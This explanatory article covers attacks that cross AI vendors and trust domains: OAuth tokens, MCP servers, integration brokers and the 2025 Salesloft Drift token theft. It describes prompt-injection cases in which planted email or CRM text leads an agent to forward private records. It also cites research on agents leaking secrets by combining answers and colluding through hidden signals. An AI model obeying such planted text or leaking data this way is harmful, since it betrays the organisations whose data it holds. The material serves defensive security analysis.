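# Attacks that cross between AI vendors, platforms and trust domains

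## How AI services from different vendors are connected

An AI ecosystem is a set of AI models, agents, tools and data services that different organisations run and connect so that they exchange data or act for one another. A chatbot on a retailer's website may write to a customer database that another company hosts, and a coding assistant may read files that another company stores. An integration is a standing connection that lets one vendor's product read or act inside another's, often for months and without a person watching each use. Integrations make these products useful, but they are also the route for ecosystem-level attacks, which cross from one organisation to another and depend on trust granted between them.

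### One request and the companies behind it

An employee of a kitchen appliance maker might ask an AI assistant to summarise complaints from a large customer, a hotel chain, and to note which faults the engineers have fixed. The complaints are in emails, the account history is in a customer database, and the record of fixes is in the code repository for the appliances' software. Three different companies run these systems, and none of them is the assistant's vendor.

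Each company's systems form a trust domain, a set of systems under one administrator who decides who may enter and what they may do. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026) defines a domain as the systems covered by a single identity provider, the service that checks who a user is. A trust boundary is the line where data or authority passes from one domain to another. The employee's question crosses four trust boundaries.

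| Boundary | Who administers the far side | What passes across |
|---|---|---|
| Appliance firm to assistant | The assistant's vendor | The question, and later the summary |
| Assistant to email | The email provider | A search one way; messages the other, some of them written by strangers |
| Assistant to customer database | The database provider | A query one way; account records the other |
| Assistant to code repository | The repository host | A search one way; notes on faults and fixes the other |

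The table simplifies who controls the accounts that the appliance firm rents. The firm's own IT staff have some control, since they decide which employees and outside applications get access. But neither they nor the database provider can inspect the assistant vendor's servers, although both depend on what happens there.

### Agents and MCP servers

The assistant in this example is an agent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that the term has no settled definition. The Forum's working description is a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for its user, often over many steps.

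The language model at the centre only produces text. Software around it, which developers call the harness, gives the model a list of tools, such as "search mailbox" or "look up account". When the model writes a call to one of them, the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes its answer. Here the model might search the mailbox for the hotel chain's name, find a message about a faulty oven timer, look up the account, and then search the repository for "timer". *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026) contrasts this with a scheduled script, noting that an agent picks its tools and intermediate steps as it goes, so nobody can list every possible action in advance. An administrator who approves the integration is therefore also approving some actions that nobody has anticipated.

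Connecting an AI assistant to other services once required separate code for each pairing. Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* gives the example of Google Drive, Slack and the design tool Figma each needing its own integration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) replaces these with a common format, which its documentation compares to a USB-C port. Anthropic created MCP and in 2025 donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

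An MCP server is a program that offers one service's tools and data in this format. The AI application, or host, runs a client for each server it connects to. The Model Context Protocol's designers made the host responsible for connection permissions and for obtaining the user's consent. The database provider, the appliance firm or a third party may run the MCP server for the database. If a third party runs it, the request passes through one more trust domain. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts users, hosts, clients, servers, authorisation servers and the databases behind them among the parties to a typical deployment, and notes that the trust between them may span several organisations.

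### How a token is granted and used

Each of the three providers should require proof that someone entitled to grant access has done so before it answers the assistant. The OAuth standard gives each application its own token, a digital key that lets it act in a user's account without the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains that an application given the password instead has to store it and gets far broader access than it needs. The user can then revoke that application's access only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it.

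To connect to the customer database, the assistant usually sends the employee's browser, with a list of requested permissions, to the database provider's authorisation server, which issues tokens. The employee logs in and approves the request on the provider's own page, so the password never passes through the assistant. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the assistant with a one-time code. The assistant's server then contacts the authorisation server directly, identifies itself with a secret that belongs to the application, and exchanges the code for an access token.

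(The employee may not see an approval page at all. An MCP extension that became stable in 2026 lets a firm's administrators connect staff to approved servers centrally, as the Model Context Protocol blog describes.)

A token's scope is the list of things it permits its holder to do. It is written as a string of words separated by spaces, each of which adds a range of access. The authorisation server defines the words, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) notes that no central registry of them exists. A scope called "read" could cover one folder at one provider and everything the user can open at another. Permission to read a few kinds of record would be enough for the hotel chain's complaints. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) says that a token should carry the minimum access its task requires,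 though "should" in internet standards leaves room for exceptions.

The assistant's vendor stores the token on its own servers, where the employee cannot see it, and attaches it to every request. The database provider checks that the token is valid and covers the request before answering. The token is usually a bearer token, which means that anyone who holds it can use it as the rightful holder could. A provider can instead tie the token to a cryptographic key, so that the sender must prove possession of the key with each request. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend but do not require this, and they note that it fails if a thief steals both the key and the token.

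The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also uses OAuth. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which tightens the older rules. According to the July 2026 release post, MCP binds an application's credentials to the authorisation server that issued them and forbids their reuse at any other, because one assistant may now deal with many such servers.

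### Refreshing and cancelling

Access tokens tend to be short-lived. The example token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts an hour. So that the employee doesn't have to log in again each time one expires, the authorisation server can also issue a refresh token, which the assistant sends only to that server to get a new access token. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most applications, and each use produces a new one, so a connection in regular use need never lapse. Agents especially need this because, as Tabata observes, they may keep working long after the user has left.

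The same durability makes a refresh token worth stealing. Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues call it an attractive target because it represents the full scope of access that the application holds. If the application runs on a server and can keep a secret, though, only that application may use its refresh tokens, so a thief also needs the secret.

Revoking a token means cancelling it so that it stops working everywhere, but in practice some tokens keep working for a time. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out a procedure in which the application sends the unwanted token to the authorisation server, which invalidates it. The user or the provider can also withdraw access directly. How quickly an access token stops working depends on how the provider designed it. Some access tokens are reference numbers that the database must look up with the authorisation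 server at each request, and these can stop working almost immediately. Others contain their own permissions and a digital signature. The database checks the signature without contacting the authorisation server, so an access token already in circulation may keep working until it expires, even if the associated refresh token has been revoked. Revocation at one provider also doesn't affect tokens issued by another, so the email provider and the repository host must each cancel their own.

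Changing a password may do nothing to any of this. The employee used the password once, on the login page, and the token has been a separate grant ever since. To some extent that is the point of OAuth, because a user can replace a password without breaking every connected application. It is less welcome to someone who changes a password in order to lock an intruder out. The guidance from Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues leaves it to each provider whether a password change cancels refresh tokens, and providers differ:

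- At Microsoft, refresh tokens that an application holds on a server stay alive when the user changes the password. They also survive a reset by an administrator in the Azure portal, though not a reset in either of two other Microsoft consoles. An explicit order to revoke the user's tokens works in every case.
- Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change* describes a stricter rule for email. A new password cancels the access and refresh tokens of applications that read a user's mail, with an exception for those built on Google's own Apps Script platform.

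If an employee connects an AI assistant to a Google mailbox and a Microsoft-hosted database, changing both passwords could end the assistant's access to the mailbox but not to the database.

### Integration brokers

Each service an assistant connects to adds a set of tokens to store and renew. An assistant that works with several hundred services needs a lot of this maintenance, and its developer may prefer to pay an integration broker, a company that stores credentials and runs integrations on behalf of other companies' agents.

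According to its documentation, Nylas, a company that sells ready-made connections to email and calendars, renews tokens for its customers. To do this, it stores the secret of each customer's application and sends it with every refresh. If a developer changes the secret at Google but forgets to update it at Nylas, every refresh fails.

When a broker is involved, the assistant asks it for the hotel chain's records, and the broker presents the token to the database provider. The appliance firm may never have heard of the broker. Because the broker holds both the refresh token and the application's secret, requiring the two to be used together gives little protection against someone who breaks into the broker.

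### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents add a difficulty unrelated to keys, because a language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in data that an AI reads, and the AI treats that text as an instruction. The Frontier Model Forum attributes this to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted outside data.

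Suppose the hotel chain's purchasing manager, as a joke, ends a complaint about oven timers by asking any AI that summarises the message to do so in rhyming couplets. The employee asks the appliance firm's assistant for a summary, and it responds in verse. The result is harmless, but a person with no account on any of the firm's systems has changed what its assistant does by sending a message. Developers train models to give outside text less weight than their users' instructions and add filters that look for planted commands, but the Forum advises against relying on detection alone.

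The damage a planted instruction can do depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, this combination creates the conditions for data theft. The assistant in the example reads private account records and mail from strangers, so if it can also send email, it has all three. One remedy the Forum discusses is to deny an agent at least one of them, for instance by allowing it to write only to approved addresses. This makes the agent somewhat less useful, and a deployer has to decide whether the tradeoff is worthwhile.

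A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The idea is older than AI agents, and the attack doesn't require planted text. For example, the appliance firm might have a scheduling bot that is allowed to read every calendar so it can find free slots. A trainee who cannot open the director's calendar asks the bot to book a meeting with the director at four on Friday and to explain any clash. The bot replies with details of the director's private appointment at that time. The calendar service followed its rules because the bot had permission to read the calendar, but nobody checked whether the trainee had permission too.

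Prompt injection can turn an agent into a confused deputy between services run by different companies. Kolhe, whose employer Okta sells identity products and so has a commercial interest in the problem, describes a hypothetical agent connected to the marketing platform HubSpot and the sales database Salesforce. Text planted in HubSpot tells the agent to forward sales records from Salesforce to an outside address. The agent uses one set of credentials to read the text and another to act on it. Each provider sees only the request it receives, which its rules allow.

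### Three ways across a boundary

An intruder can get the appliance firm's customer records without attacking the firm or the database provider. The simplest way is to copy the database token from the assistant vendor's servers. The intruder can then send queries from anywhere, and the provider will answer them as if they came from the assistant until the token is cancelled.

Poisoned software works from inside the components that connect an assistant to other services. The assistant's connectors contain code that the vendor's developers took from elsewhere, and outside MCP servers run code written by others. Hostile code in one of these components can use any access tokens it can reach. It can also plant instructions, because tool output goes directly into the text that the model reads, as the Frontier Model Forum points out. Replacing the tokens does little good until someone has found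 and removed the hostile code, because it would pick up the new ones.

An attacker can control an agent through text it obeys, without stealing a key or changing any software. The real assistant then queries the customer database with its own valid token, within its scope. Tying the token to a cryptographic key doesn't prevent this, though it would stop a thief who had copied only the token. Revoking the token does stop the queries, but it also disconnects the assistant from the database for everything else the employee uses it for.

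## What separates an ecosystem-level attack from an attack on one system

Almost any attack over the internet involves machines with different owners, since the intruder's laptop and the victim's server rarely belong to the same person. An ecosystem-level attack is narrower than that. Three conditions describe it:

- Crossing: the path runs through at least two domains that different organisations administer, not counting the attacker's own.
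- Trust: at least one step succeeds because one of these organisations had granted trust to another, for instance through a token or an automatic update.
- Visibility: no single operator can see the whole path or stop it.

An ecosystem-level attack must cross between organisations and rely on trust between them. Typically no single operator can see the whole attack, but this is not required, because an attack that one operator could have watched from end to end may still meet both conditions.

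If the appliance firm runs both its scheduling bot and its calendars, the case of the trainee who learned of the director's appointment does not meet the crossing condition, because the trainee never left the firm's own domain. If two companies lose data in the same week because both failed to install the same software update, that case does not meet the trust condition. The case of an intruder who copies the database token from the assistant vendor's servers meets both conditions.

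Planted text is a less obvious case. Suppose a stranger emails the appliance firm about an oven timer, and text in the email leads the assistant to fetch account records. The fetch succeeds because the database provider accepts the assistant's token, so that step meets the trust condition even though nobody at the firm trusts the stranger.

### What one operator can see and stop

A single operator can sometimes end an attack. The database provider can revoke a stolen token on its own to stop the theft of its records, but it can do nothing about the intruder who is still inside the assistant vendor's servers with other customers' tokens. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, notes more generally in *Defending Against Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2021) that organisations rarely control their whole supply chain and cannot compel every company in it to act promptly.

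The path of an attack across several systems can be harder to detect than to block. *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a research department's agent that logs a bug fix in a project called Titan. The marketing department's agent, instructed to keep customers informed, includes the fix in a customer email. Titan is a secret codename, but this is recorded only in the research department's files. Each agent acted reasonably given the information it had.

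Wu and Gong prove that a check that uses only one agent's information cannot reliably catch such a violation. Any harmful sequence of actions can be matched with a harmless one that looks identical to that agent. The check must treat both the same way, so it either allows the harmful sequence or blocks the harmless one. This result follows almost directly from their definition, which requires every action to pass its local check, but it explains why a more intelligent model would not solve the problem by itself.

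Wu and Gong also tested eight models on 160 simulated workflows in which carrying out the task would break a rule. The violation rate ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 98% for GPT-5.4-mini. For the best models, it fell almost to zero when the data stayed within one department, which suggests that the boundary mattered, not just the model's caution. However, most of these workflows ran inside one simulated organisation, where a common enforcement system is possible. Wu and Gong built such a system, in which one department's checker can send yes-or-no queries to another's, and it cut the rates to between 3% and 6%. Separate companies would first have to agree to answer each other's queries.

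### Removing the connection

An attack on a connected system can have little to do with the connection. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 197 works on the security of systems with several AI agents and proposes a counterfactual test of whether the harm would stay, shrink or disappear if the connection were removed. It gives the possible outcomes four labels, which the examples in the table apply to the appliance firm.

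| Label | Without the connection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The harm stays much the same | An intruder guesses a database administrator's password; disconnecting the assistant changes nothing |
| Amplified | The harm is still possible, but less likely, smaller or shorter | Planted text makes the assistant write a false summary; with database access, it also corrupts the records |
| Composition-induced | The harm disappears | Two agents each give a harmless answer, and the answers together reveal a secret |
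| Structural | The comparison makes no sense | Two suppliers' bidding agents secretly agree on the price of oven timers |

A bidder cannot collude alone, so removing the relation between bidders also removes the collusion being studied. For structural harms, Yang, Xu and colleagues recommend keeping the relation and varying it, for example by changing which agents can exchange messages.

Whether a harm is inherited or composition-induced can depend on who suffers it. Suppose an intruder steals the database token from the assistant's vendor. The vendor would have suffered a break-in even without the integration, so its harm is inherited. The appliance firm's harm is composition-induced, because without the integration there would have been no token to steal.

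The counterfactual is a good check on the trust condition, since an inherited harm doesn't depend on trust between the parties. It doesn't replace the crossing condition, because the survey covers any participants that can affect one another, and one company may own them all.

Yang, Xu and colleagues describe each attack as a path from an adversary, through one or more interfaces, to a risk. The adversary may start outside the system, as an ordinary user, as one of the participating agents, or in control of shared infrastructure. Interfaces are the points where influence passes on: entry to the system, messages between agents, stored memory, the handover or use of authority, group decisions, and the monitoring that may interrupt any of these. The risk is the failure at the end, such as a leak or an action beyond anyone's permission. In the appliance firm's case, a stranger's text enters through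 the mailbox, reaches the assistant as a message, acquires authority when the assistant uses its database token, and ends as a leak of account records. Someone who checked each step separately might find nothing wrong. (The survey also has a five-part scheme for judging defences along such a path.)

Few studies have compared attacks on connected agents with attacks on a single agent. Of the 44 evaluation studies in the survey, 21 examined harms that a single agent could also suffer, but only six of those tried the attack on a single agent. An overlapping group of 36 studied harms with no single-agent counterpart, and 12 of them varied the relation between agents that was under study. The rest show that an attack works in a connected system, but not whether the connections made a difference. The experiments also provide little evidence about separate organisations, because 42 of the 44 fixed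 the membership in advance and the other two let the system create new agents under one administrator. Yang, Xu and colleagues add that connecting agents can also make a system safer, depending on the design.

Calling a real incident an ecosystem-level attack is a judgement, because nobody can test what would have happened without the connection between the systems. The judgement applies only to the path the intruder took, because an intruder who found no token at the assistant's vendor might have looked for another way in.

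### Seven challenges, and one person's salary

Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems*, begin with ownership. They consider agents that belong to different organisations and have no common authority above them, and they assume that a single agent is malicious. They list these challenges:

- Unvetted grouping: agents form temporary teams as they work, and an agent that nobody has checked may join.
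- Collusion: agents with different owners coordinate through hidden signals, such as the number of decimal places in a price.
- Conflicting incentives: a drug company's agent steers a hospital's agent towards its owner's products.
- Drift in self-tuning: one organisation's poisoned training update spreads to another that reuses it.
- Obscured provenance: auditors with separate logs cannot trace a bad trade back to an altered forecast at another firm.
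- Context bypass: permitted answers from several agents combine into a forbidden one.
- Confidentiality against integrity: encryption hides a patient's data from the agents that produce a prescription, and they then cannot vouch for the version the patient shows a pharmacy.

These are plausible scenarios, not incidents. Context bypass is the easiest to follow in detail, because it needs only two questions.

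Suppose a company forbids revealing any individual's salary but lets outsiders see statistical summaries. A contractor asks the payroll agent for the highest salary in the AI research department. The agent replies with $310,000, a department statistic that names nobody. The contractor then asks the human resources agent who the department's highest-paid person is, and it gives a name but no salary. From the two answers together, the contractor knows what that person earns.

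Hiding the payroll tables from outsiders doesn't help, since the contractor never opened them. A filter that examines each reply separately will pass both replies. The payroll agent could refuse to give maximums, because a maximum is somebody's salary, but averages can leak salaries too. If ten people earn $100,000 on average, and the average falls to $95,000 when one of them leaves, then the person who left earned $145,000 (ten times 100,000, less nine times 95,000). If the human resources agent names the person who left, the contractor can work out that person's salary.

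The leak is composition-induced under the counterfactual test, because with access to only one agent the contractor would have a name or a figure but not both. Ko and colleagues set the example inside one company, so it meets the crossing condition only with a change such as having an outside firm run the payroll service. Neither firm's own logs would then contain both halves of the conversation.

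Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested leaks of this kind in 119 invented scenarios, some harmful and some innocent. They split the data among agents so that none could reveal the secret alone. One agent might match customer numbers to names, another to purchases, and a third might hold insurance claims. An attacking agent that questioned all three could work out that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan in advance, so the results show what a well-prepared attacker can do.

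When each defending agent judged requests alone, two of the three models tested blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive queries. When the defenders pooled their records of past queries and any one of them could veto an answer, they blocked 86% to 90%, and 66% to 70% of innocent tasks succeeded. Defenders that kept their records to themselves but were asked to guess what the questioner might be piecing together blocked 89% to 97%, but only 53% to 62% of innocent tasks succeeded. Separate companies can therefore prevent some of these leaks without sharing logs, if they are willing to turn away more legitimate requests.

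### How exposure grows with each connection

Suppose the appliance firm depends on 20 suppliers, and each has a 2% chance of a compromise in any given year. Both numbers are illustrative. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so that one supplier's trouble says nothing about another's. The chance that a particular supplier gets through the year safely is 0.98, and the chance that all 20 do is 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.67. The chance of at least one compromise is what remains:

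1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33, or about 33%

If each supplier independently had a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be about 10% with five suppliers and about 64% with 50. Adding suppliers raises the overall risk even if no supplier's security gets worse.

When suppliers share a supplier of their own, their risks are no longer independent. In the extreme case, all 20 suppliers keep their tokens with the same integration broker, and only a break-in at the broker can compromise them. The chance of any compromise in a year drops to 2%, but a compromise hits all 20 at once. Under independence, the chance of all 20 being compromised in the same year is about 1 in 10^34. The average number of compromised suppliers is 0.4 a year in both cases. More realistically, the broker adds its own 2% risk to the risks the suppliers already had. The chance of at least one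 compromise then rises only slightly, to about 35%, but this includes a 2% chance each year of losing all 20 together. The firm can't tell which situation it is in unless it knows who its suppliers' suppliers are.

The shared component can be a registry or a model as well as a company that stores keys. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes work in which one malicious entry in a shared registry of agent "skills" could reach every agent that installed skills automatically. Yang, Xu and colleagues note that agents with the same underlying model, prompts or sources tend to behave alike. Planted text that works on one supplier's agent may well work on other suppliers' agents that use the same model.

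Agents also open routes between previously unconnected services. Before the appliance firm connected its assistant, nothing in the mailbox could affect the customer database. An assistant connected to three services creates six one-way routes among them (3 × 2), and one connected to 20 creates 380 (20 × 19). Most of these routes are useless to an attacker. A route is dangerous when outsiders can write text at one end and there is something worth taking or changing at the other. Schneider (2026), in *AI agents as attack pivots*, calls this arrangement a trust bridge.

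Verizon (2026), the American telecoms company, analysed more than 22,000 data breaches for its annual report and found third-party involvement in 48% of them, a share 60% higher than the year before. This is a share of the breaches that occurred, so it cannot be used for the 2% in the calculation. It also covers all third parties, with or without AI.

### Whether this is only the familiar supply-chain attack

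Attackers have been reaching companies through their suppliers for years. In 2020, intruders got into the servers on which SolarWinds built its IT management software and inserted a backdoor, which customers then installed with a routine update. That attack meets all three conditions, although it didn't involve AI.

Definitions of the older term differ in how much of the present subject they cover. CISA reserves "software supply chain attack" for cases where someone tampers with a vendor's software before it reaches the customer. This excludes the theft of a token from an assistant's vendor, because the thief alters no software. CISA calls that a trusted relationship attack, and MITRE D3FEND, a public catalogue of attack and defence techniques, lists it as *Trusted Relationship*. ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, covers both with a broader definition, an attack on a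 supplier followed by an attack on a customer through that supplier. It studied 24 such cases from January 2020 to early July 2021, and about 62% of the attacks on customers exploited trust in the supplier.

The objection is therefore largely correct for stolen tokens and poisoned software. Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026) reports that Verizon treats the Salesloft Drift breach, which began with a chatbot's tokens, as a clear example of a third-party breach. The salary leak also has a long history. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) showed that combining anonymised data that organisations had released independently could breach people's privacy. It also proved that differential privacy, which adds random noise to published results, resists such combinations. Ko and colleagues doubt that this protection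 carries over easily to agents, whose answers change during a conversation.

Planted text fits the older categories less well. ENISA's definition of a supply-chain attack requires both the supplier and the customer to be targets, so an incident in which nobody attacked a supplier probably doesn't qualify. When a stranger's email steers the appliance firm's assistant, nobody has broken into the email provider, the assistant's vendor or the database provider. Schneider, a consultant who sells security assessments of AI agents, points out that the attacker never obtains the credentials, which is a reason not to call it credential abuse either.

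The agent is then a confused deputy. That idea is old, but it seems new that a deputy can be confused so easily. An attacker can do it with an ordinary sentence in any field the agent reads, and the agent may hold credentials for a dozen companies' systems. The usual integrity checks don't help much. A software installer can compare a file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the one its publisher listed. A match shows that nobody has altered the file since, but not what the plain-language instructions inside it will lead an agent to do.

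Agents also acquire new suppliers while they work. In *SOK*, a separate survey, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast conventional software, whose components a developer can list and check before release, with agents that find theirs during a task. In their example, a company's agent booking a trip to a conference in Berlin searches the web for hotels, finds a blog that promises a corporate discount, and downloads and runs code that the blog recommends. The blogger has become a supplier to the company without anyone there knowing. The agent's output may later become another agent's input, so a planted instruction can spread from agent to agent even if the software has no flaws.

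CISA advises buyers to ask for an inventory of the components in each product they consider. That is still good advice for the assistant itself, but no inventory made at purchase could have listed the blog. A company could restrict its agent to approved sites and approved code, which would restore something close to an ordinary supply chain, but the agent would then miss some of the discounts.

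## Salesloft Drift, 2025: one chatbot's keys opened hundreds of companies' data

In August 2025, an intruder used tokens stolen from Salesloft, a sales software company, to copy customer records belonging to hundreds of other companies. Salesloft owned Drift, a website chatbot it had bought the year before. Visitors to a client's website typed questions into Drift, which turned promising conversations into sales leads in the client's customer database, usually hosted by Salesforce. To do this, Drift needed standing access to each client's Salesforce account, and Salesloft kept the tokens that granted it.

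### From a code repository to customers' records

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, to investigate, and published the findings on its *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code. The intruder downloaded code, added a guest user and set up workflows, which are jobs that GitHub runs automatically. Mandiant also found that the intruder took secrets stored as environment variables, which are settings a program reads when it starts, often including passwords and keys.

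The intruder then entered Drift's Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud environment and took the tokens for Drift's integrations. The intruder may have used the secrets from the earlier months to get in, but Salesloft's notices don't explain this step. They also don't explain how the intruder got into the GitHub account, which The Hacker News (2025) listed as unknown in September.

Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google's threat intelligence group report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that the exports from Salesforce began as early as 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The group labels the unidentified intruder UNC6395. The intruder automated the theft with a program that counted each victim's Salesforce accounts, sales opportunities, users and support tickets, then downloaded records.

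Cloudflare, which runs and protects websites for other companies, had put Drift on its own site so that visitors could get in touch. Cloudflare (2025) later reconstructed what the intruder did in its Salesforce account:

- 12 August: the intruder logged in with the stolen credential and listed the kinds of record in the account.
- 13 and 14 August: the intruder studied how Cloudflare organised its support tickets, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow.
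- 16 August: after almost two days of silence, the intruder returned to count the tickets.
- 17 August: the intruder switched to a different server, exported the text of the tickets in just over three minutes, and deleted the record of the export job.

Deleting the job didn't remove the underlying logs, which is how Cloudflare could piece the export together.

### One supplier, hundreds of companies

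Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree linked to third-party AI*. Tyler McLellan, a Google analyst, told the outlet that a single token stolen from Salesloft had given access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift. The intruder therefore did not have to break into each company, even though each had separately decided to connect the chatbot.

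The 700 companies were "potentially affected", so they may not all have lost data. Salesforce referred to a "small number" of customers, which could still mean 700 given how many it has. The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. Several of them sell computer security. The Record reported that Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all said the thief had taken information about their customers, and Cyber Daily reported the same of Tanium. Their own defences were mostly irrelevant because the thief had attacked their supplier.

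The attackers could reach services other than Salesforce. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift compromised en masse, impacting all third-party integrations* found 58 outside tools in Drift's integration guide, so a client's exposure depended on how many it had connected. Mandiant identified one victim that may have been a former customer. If so, the company had stopped using Drift without cancelling the chatbot's access.

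### Keys inside support tickets

The customer records were valuable partly because people had typed credentials into them. Larsen and colleagues judge that the intruder mainly wanted to harvest these credentials. After exporting the records, the intruder searched them for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a company that stores large datasets for businesses. Such searches are easy because many keys have a recognisable format and free programs can look for them.

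Cloudflare customers may paste logs or keys into a support ticket to help staff fix a broken website, although Cloudflare never asked for keys. The text then stays in the ticket. When Cloudflare searched the stolen tickets, it found 104 of its own API tokens, which let a program use a customer's Cloudflare services. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

If the appliance firm had pasted one of those tokens into a ticket, an intruder at Salesloft could have reached the firm's website settings, even though the firm had never used Drift and may not have known that Cloudflare did. Cloudflare could cancel the tokens it had issued, but only the firm or Amazon could cancel an AWS key pasted into a ticket. Cloudflare therefore told customers to replace any credentials they had ever shared in a ticket.

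The intruder seems to have tried out such keys during the campaign. On 9 August, three days before the first login to Cloudflare's Salesforce account, the intruder tested a token that Cloudflare had issued to a customer. The test failed because the token was invalid. Cloudflare doesn't know where the intruder got the token, but suggests it could have been in another Drift client's records.

It is less clear whether the stolen keys led to a second wave of break-ins. Mandiant had seen no further use of them by late August. In November 2025, someone used tokens belonging to Gainsight, which sells customer-relationship software, to query its clients' Salesforce accounts. Google counted more than 200 potentially affected accounts and thought the attackers were probably a group behind other recent thefts from Salesforce customers, according to CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers hit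 by yet another third-party vendor breach*. Gainsight had been a Drift victim. According to TechRadar's *Salesforce says customer data may be exposed in Gainsight incident*, a member of the extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have entered Gainsight with secrets from the Drift theft.

The investigation gives little support to that claim. Gainsight's chief technology officer reports in *How We Accelerated a Year of Security Work in Weeks* that the apparent attackers sent Mandiant a file of 285 tokens, none created after August 2023. That was more than a year and a half before the intrusion at Salesloft began. An intruder could in principle have found an old copy in 2025, but Gainsight found no such set of tokens in its current systems or backups, and a year of logs showed no intruder. Gainsight has an interest in this conclusion, though two outside firms investigated. The firms could not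 establish where the tokens came from.

### Valid tokens from unfamiliar addresses

Salesforce had issued the tokens to Drift at its clients' request, and accepted them from anyone who presented them. Both Salesforce and Google's analysts reported that the theft didn't involve a vulnerability in the core platform. Salesforce had an obvious interest in saying so, but Microsoft's *Defending SaaS-based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) reached the same conclusion a year later, after reviewing this theft and similar ones. Requiring strong passwords and a second login code didn't protect clients, because Drift's connection used neither.

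Microsoft found that this kind of activity often looked just like an integration's ordinary work and did not trigger the usual alerts for suspicious logins. In Krebs on Security (2025), Joshua Wright, a security specialist who coined the term "authorization sprawl", similarly explains that an attacker who stays within the access already granted to a user often escapes notice.

The intruder's requests differed from Drift's in their source addresses, which a client could check. Drift's requests came from a published list of internet addresses, while the intruder's came from rented cloud servers and from Tor, a network that hides where a connection starts. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on Okta's Salesforce account and failed because Okta accepted connections only from approved addresses. Setting up this restriction took Okta considerable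 effort, and many other online services don't offer it.

Okta also recommends tying each token to a cryptographic key. But the intruder had been inside the cloud environment where Drift kept its tokens, and might have found the keys there too.

No one involved could see the whole attack. Salesloft could have noticed the intruder in its GitHub account, but the queries ran on Salesforce's machines. Each client had logs of only its own account. Salesforce was in the best position to notice one unfamiliar address querying many clients. In November, it did detect requests that used Gainsight's tokens but didn't come from Gainsight's addresses.

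### What customers could know at each date

The affected companies learned about the theft in stages, and the early notices left out what they most needed to know.

| Date in 2025 | What customers learned | What they could not yet know |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August | Drift had a "security issue", and administrators had to reconnect it to Salesforce | That a thief had used its tokens to copy records |
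| 26 August | Google described the thefts and the search for keys | That the thief had tokens for other services too |
| 28 August | Google warned that every token stored in or connected to Drift might be compromised | How the intruder had got in |
| 6 September | Salesloft traced the intrusion to its GitHub account | How the intruder had entered that account |

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its marketplace. According to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025), this ended the intruder's access to clients' Salesforce accounts through Drift. It did not recover the data already copied or disable any AWS keys in it.

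In its notice that day, Salesloft presented the revocation as a precaution and, as Krebs on Security points out, gave no hint that anyone had already stolen the tokens. An administrator who followed the instructions would have reconnected the chatbot and had no reason to search old tickets for passwords. Cloudflare had no indication that the notice concerned it until Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August, six days after the export. It told its own customers on 2 September, 16 days after the export, once it had worked out whose data was in the tickets.

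Salesloft had also wrongly assured customers that they were unaffected if they didn't connect Drift to Salesforce. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had taken tokens for Drift Email as well, and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Elastic, a search software company, never received a notice that it was affected, but it checked anyway and found that its Salesforce account was untouched and one mailbox had been exposed through Drift Email.

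Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally by replacing the secrets that identified Drift to other services, but it could not cancel API keys that customers managed themselves. After the wider warning, customers who had connected Drift with such keys had to cancel each one at the service that issued it. Salesforce cut off Drift on 27 August and Salesloft's other products the next day, although Mandiant later found no evidence of anything beyond limited reconnaissance in Salesloft's main application.

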